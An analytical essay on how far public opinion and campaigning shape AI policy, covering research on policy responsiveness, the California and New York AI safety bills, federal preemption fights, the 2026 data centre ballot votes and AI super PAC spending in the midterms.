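The best-known study of this question is discouraging. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among middle-income people and the richest tenth, recorded which interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

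Support among average citizens predicted adoption when considered alone, but the relationship almost disappeared once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of the affluent and interest groups. In their model, where a larger number means more influence, average citizens scored 0.03, the affluent 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. Changes with 80% public support happened only about 43% of the time, which is discouraging for campaigners who rely on polls showing similar support for AI safety rules.

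Critics have challenged the claim that average citizens have no influence. The rich and the middle class usually agree, so a statistical model has trouble separating their effects. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. With so few cases, a gap that small could be due to chance. Omar Bashir pointed out that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that the method could miss influence by ordinary citizens.

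The critics' case is strong enough that nobody should tell AI campaigners public opinion is useless, but it doesn't show that a popular policy will pass by itself. When the two income groups agree, ordinary people may get what they want because richer people want it too. The groups largely agree on AI, though Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, professional jobs and more education put somewhat less weight on safety.

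Legislators may be more receptive to AI safety proposals when the public is paying attention to the issue. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with policy in the American states on 39 issues and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more public attention. Pepper Culpepper's work on corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan suggests why. When voters ignore a technical subject, politicians tend to defer to business managers, who know it well and care about the result. Politicians have more to lose by deferring once voters start paying attention.

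Gilens and Page's results suggest that greater public attention may have only a limited effect, because the issues they studied were already prominent enough for a pollster to ask about. Attention to AI in general also isn't enough. Voters could be furious about data centres and chatbots while the rules for choosing an auditor remained obscure, and company lobbyists would have the most influence over those rules.

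### Advice from people who do the lobbying

The rest of the advice on persuading legislators comes mostly from the experience of advocates, who have an interest in believing that their methods work. García Martínez recalls a politician who interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier. This fits the research on telling people exactly what to do, but the next step can be as small as asking a minister a question, which is specific even if the policy behind it isn't.

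Many advocates recommend giving legislators ready-made bill text, because legislators have few staff and little time for drafting. ControlAI offered MPs a complete draft before Sobel introduced his bill. Some research supports this approach. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied model bills from a conservative business-backed group in the United States and found that legislators with less time and help were more likely to rely on them. In 2019, *USA Today* and its partners identified about 10,000 state bills copied almost entirely from outside groups over eight years. More than 2,100 of them had become law. Those groups often had allies in power, so the text alone doesn't explain their success. Opponents can also attack a bill for having been written by lobbyists.

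García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a bill are essential and compromise on the rest. In her example, someone who prefers a carbon tax might accept an emissions trading system. Similarly, an AI campaign might accept a different testing agency or a longer deadline, but not a bill that lets a company release a model that fails its tests.

Advocates also look for sponsors from both parties. Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found that members of Congress who attract more co-sponsors from the other party are more successful at advancing their bills. These members may also choose easier subjects, so recruiting one Republican won't necessarily advance a difficult bill. S. 2938 has had a sponsor from each party since September 2025 but has not left its committee.

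García Martínez found that a politician's background, such as a computer science degree or a child who works in technology, made more difference to a briefing than their party did. She advises giving every party the same message, since politicians compare notes. A single message may be easier to use in Britain than in the United States. Schiff notes in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, but that later developments raised doubts about whether it would stay that way.

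Researchers have tested briefings more directly than any other part of this advice. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that, while working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, choosing at random which information each would get. The briefings made legislators more likely to support the bills, and colleagues took cues from those he had briefed. García Martínez describes support spreading similarly at Westminster. However, Zelizer's legislators were considering a specific bill that they could co-sponsor that week.

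## What happened when proposals met organised opposition?

Polls measure what people say when nobody is lobbying them. In the United States, several AI proposals have now been through lobbying, amendments, vetoes and elections. Companies won large concessions on state safety laws but have not persuaded Congress to override those laws. Data centre developers lost nearly every local vote in November 2026.

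### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had organised.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would drive companies out of the state, that Congress should set the rules instead, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also objected.

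In August, Wiener made concessions. He replaced a proposed state agency with a smaller board, dropped the threat of perjury charges over safety certificates, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Most of the other opponents still objected. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

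Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and also leaves out smaller models. His stated objection therefore can't fully explain the veto. The two bills differed much more in how much they demanded than in which models they covered.

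| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 as signed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully before they start training it | No requirement |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Cloud providers | Must identify customers who could train a large model | No requirement |
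| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster. An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement shortly before the final vote.

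Both bills were detailed, so comparing them is more useful for judging the effect of severity than the effect of detail. The milder bill, SB 53, passed, but severity wasn't the only difference. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in a June 2025 report they recommended published safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those ideas, which made it hard for Newsom to reject. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal rules instead.

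### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The version passed that month would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

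Technology companies and investors appealed to Governor Kathy Hochul. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, which gives them considerable power over the text. Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with California's wording. She signed it in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to drop the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines by 90% and apply the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

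The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's, and gained a new oversight office. Hochul's version therefore differs from the Californian law, but it replaced a rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market with duties to publish and report.

In both states, opponents lost in the legislature but got much of what they wanted from the governor. A campaign that focuses only on legislators may win a large majority for a bill that the governor can then rewrite or veto.

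### The fight over preemption

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

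Neither vote is a good measure of how Congress viewed the moratorium. The House passed the whole budget bill 215 to 214, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have opposed it. The Senate vote exaggerates the opposition. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that even the moratorium's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it from the bill. Cruz had not changed his mind about state laws, but by then his side had clearly lost.

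The opponents' demand, to remove one clause from one bill before a vote that week, was easy to explain. Unlike supporters of safety laws, they also had the advantage of only needing Congress to do nothing. Supporters of preemption have kept trying, mostly with narrower proposals.

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Block state AI regulation for 10 years | The House passed it and the Senate removed it |
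| June 2025 | Block it for five years, with exceptions for children's safety and artists | Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the deal with Cruz, abandoned it within days |
| November 2025 | Add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congressional leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order, which threatens lawsuits and the loss of federal funds | In force, but it cannot repeal state laws |
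| June 2026 | Block state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act: block new state duties on frontier developers in several areas | In House committees |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that keeps stricter state laws | No published bill text by the end of the month |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the November attempt, which came less than five months after the 99-to-1 vote. That defeat did not settle the matter, partly because the companies still had the same reasons for wanting a single national rule.

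The June 2026 draft offered twice-yearly audits of frontier companies in return for the three-year freeze on state laws, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

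The FRONTIER Act was narrower and started with five cosponsors, including members of both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If its sponsors adopt the November outline, supporters of preemption will have gone from blocking almost all state AI rules to replacing only weak ones. That would be a large retreat for the industry, and its opponents would have forced it without passing a federal law of their own. California and New York kept their state AI laws.

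### Forty of 41 local votes

Campaigns against data centres have grown much faster than campaigns for rules on AI models. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, had counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 states by March 2025. It estimated that opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. In the following three months, local groups opposed 30 projects, and 20 of them, worth $98 billion by the firm's estimate, were blocked or delayed. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancelled projects in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

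These figures are old, and they combine blocked projects, which won't be built at that site, with delayed ones, which may open a year late. Developers may also blame protesters for cancellations that had more to do with money.

The votes on November 3, 2026 are firmer evidence. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters sided with restriction in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters there approved outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and bans on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts in four other towns. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

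Towns with strong opposition were the most likely to hold a vote, so 40 out of 41 does not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. Some of the measures, including several in Illinois, were advisory, so officials can ignore them.

Still, data centre opponents did far better than supporters of gun background checks, who led comfortably in polls and then lost in Maine and barely won in Nevada. One reason may be that cautious voters prefer to keep things as they are. In Maine that meant rejecting a new law, while in Granville it meant keeping a new industry out of town. The same caution could help a pause on frontier AI, but it would hurt a law that took existing chatbots off the market.

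### Why a building is easier to stop

A data centre is built in a specific place, so the people who live nearby know it affects them. The local officials who can refuse a permit usually have to decide on a set date, so an organiser can tell residents where to go, when, and what to ask for. These officials live nearby and often won office by a few hundred votes, which makes 200 residents in a small town hall hard to ignore.

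Data centres also suit local campaigns because residents would bear the harms, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity prices, land use and local control among voters' concerns. A town that refuses a data centre gives up jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use ChatGPT.

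A frontier model has no equivalent planning hearing. Its developer can train it in one state, test it in another and sell it everywhere, and no town council has authority over the model's capabilities. Campaigners can ask Congress for a hearing, but it may never schedule one.

Local refusals can also leave the total amount of computing almost unchanged. Suppose a company needs one site and has 10 candidates, each with a 70% chance of refusing. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 10 refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the company has about a 97% chance of finding a site. Searching takes time and money, which might slow AI development a little.

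Local anger can reach state politics, though. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Democrats running for offices at every level campaigned on data centres. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters understood that the politicians who were closing their schools were also "giving billions to data centers".

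That argument is about schools and taxes, so a legislature persuaded by it could raise taxes on data centres, write no rules for frontier models, and still feel that it had dealt with AI.

### Two camps of AI money

AI companies and their leaders funded both sides of the election fight. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the network received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

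The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, which does not have to disclose its donors. Anthropic says the group may not spend the money on elections, but a gift restricted in this way can still free other donations for campaigning.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The often-quoted figure of $250 million includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which has its own disputes with Congress.

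The most expensive AI fight was over Alex Bores's run in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

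Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, despite having larger financial backing. Leading the Future could claim to have punished the author of a safety law, which may frighten other legislators. But it did not get an opponent of such laws elected, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. One crowded primary in a Manhattan district is too little evidence to show that either side's spending decided the result.

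Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. A researcher at Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the threat to jobs. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

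Spending on safe seats can also give a group a high success rate, and the winners may be grateful even though they were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses the example of Fairshake, the main crypto network. A Fairshake spokesman said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. But they won all 74 races in which they were already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

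### Advertisements about anything but AI

In an investigation for Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. One arm of Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on whom they wanted to reach.

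This makes the results hard to interpret, because voters' response to an advertisement about Trump doesn't show whether they want AI companies to face safety tests. The choice of topic suggests that neither network thought AI was the best subject for winning votes, even though one of them exists to promote AI safety.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours regulation, took the opposite approach and spent $2.5 million against Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026). It then announced a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans who had voted for the version of the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium.

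Curi reports that polls commissioned by Tomorrow Together found voters in those four districts more worried about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centres. These voters also trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Tomorrow Together had an interest in those results, and in national polls most people had trusted neither party or been unsure. But the advertisements show how a politician's vote can turn a technical dispute into a simple accusation. Most people have never heard of preemption, but they can understand that their representative voted to stop their state from regulating AI.

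### Contested races

In close races, most Republicans backed by either side lost. The table uses results from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation.

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), linked to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (D) |
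| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
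| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so AI was at least a visible part of that race.

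Democrats won six of these seven races, and it made little difference which side of the AI industry had spent the money. The Republican backed by Public First lost in Alabama, and the one backed by Leading the Future lost in South Carolina. One would expect this if people were voting for or against a party rather than a position on AI.

### How much did AI matter?

Democrats did very well in the election generally, winning Senate races in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas for the first time in decades. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and most voters named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's most important issue. Husted and Marshall lost after Tomorrow Together's advertisements, but so did Republicans it had not targeted. Sherrod Brown, who won in Ohio, was a well-known former senator, though he also made data centres central to his campaign and called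 Husted "the face of data centers".

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), however, cites NBC exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In September, AI had come last of 13 issues in a poll of registered voters.

Both can be true, because a voter can call five or six issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, so a farmer worried about water and an engineer worried about superintelligence would have given the same answer. People who had already decided to vote Democratic for other reasons could still say that AI mattered to them.

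To separate AI's effect from other influences, a campaign would need to run advertisements about AI in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with similar areas that saw none. Neither industry network seems to have done this, or at least neither has published it. The votes on data centres are therefore the best evidence from the election that AI changed how people voted, because voters were deciding on data centres, or wider kinds of development that included them, rather than on a candidate or party.

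### What the new majority has promised

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January. According to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), regulating AI will be a high priority for them, but they will face stiff opposition from the Trump administration. In the House, Representative Greg Casar wants to begin with a short bill against recursive self-improvement, and Ted Lieu, who is joining the leadership, wants to pass his Kill Switch Act. Neither the House leadership nor the Democratic caucus appears to have promised a vote on the full Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

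The race for Senate majority leader has produced more detailed promises. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for a "day-one plan" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement. He also suggested a special committee on AI.

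Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job, replied within days. He would bring forward bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making developers liable for harm, and would set up a joint committee of both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). Hickenlooper had a vote that the candidates badly wanted, which most AI campaigners lack.

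Democrats can use committees to hold hearings and demand documents without a new law. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey joking that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". But hearings alone may not lead to legislation. Schumer made AI a priority in 2023 and held private meetings with executives and experts, but Congress passed no frontier safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a group that campaigns on AI policy, blame the secrecy of the meetings, though the lack of agreement between the parties seems at least as important.

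A new law needs Republican votes. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 Senate votes, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. A testing bill such as S. 2938, which already has a Republican sponsor, might get 60 votes, but a permanent ban on superintelligence is very unlikely to get 67 while Trump is president.

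Democrats could still hold a House vote on a ban, knowing that the ban would fail later. As with the Senate's 2015 vote to repeal Obama's health care law, the result would be weak evidence of how members would vote if the ban could become law. But the vote would put every representative on record, and the 2025 moratorium showed that campaigners can use a recorded vote more than a year later.
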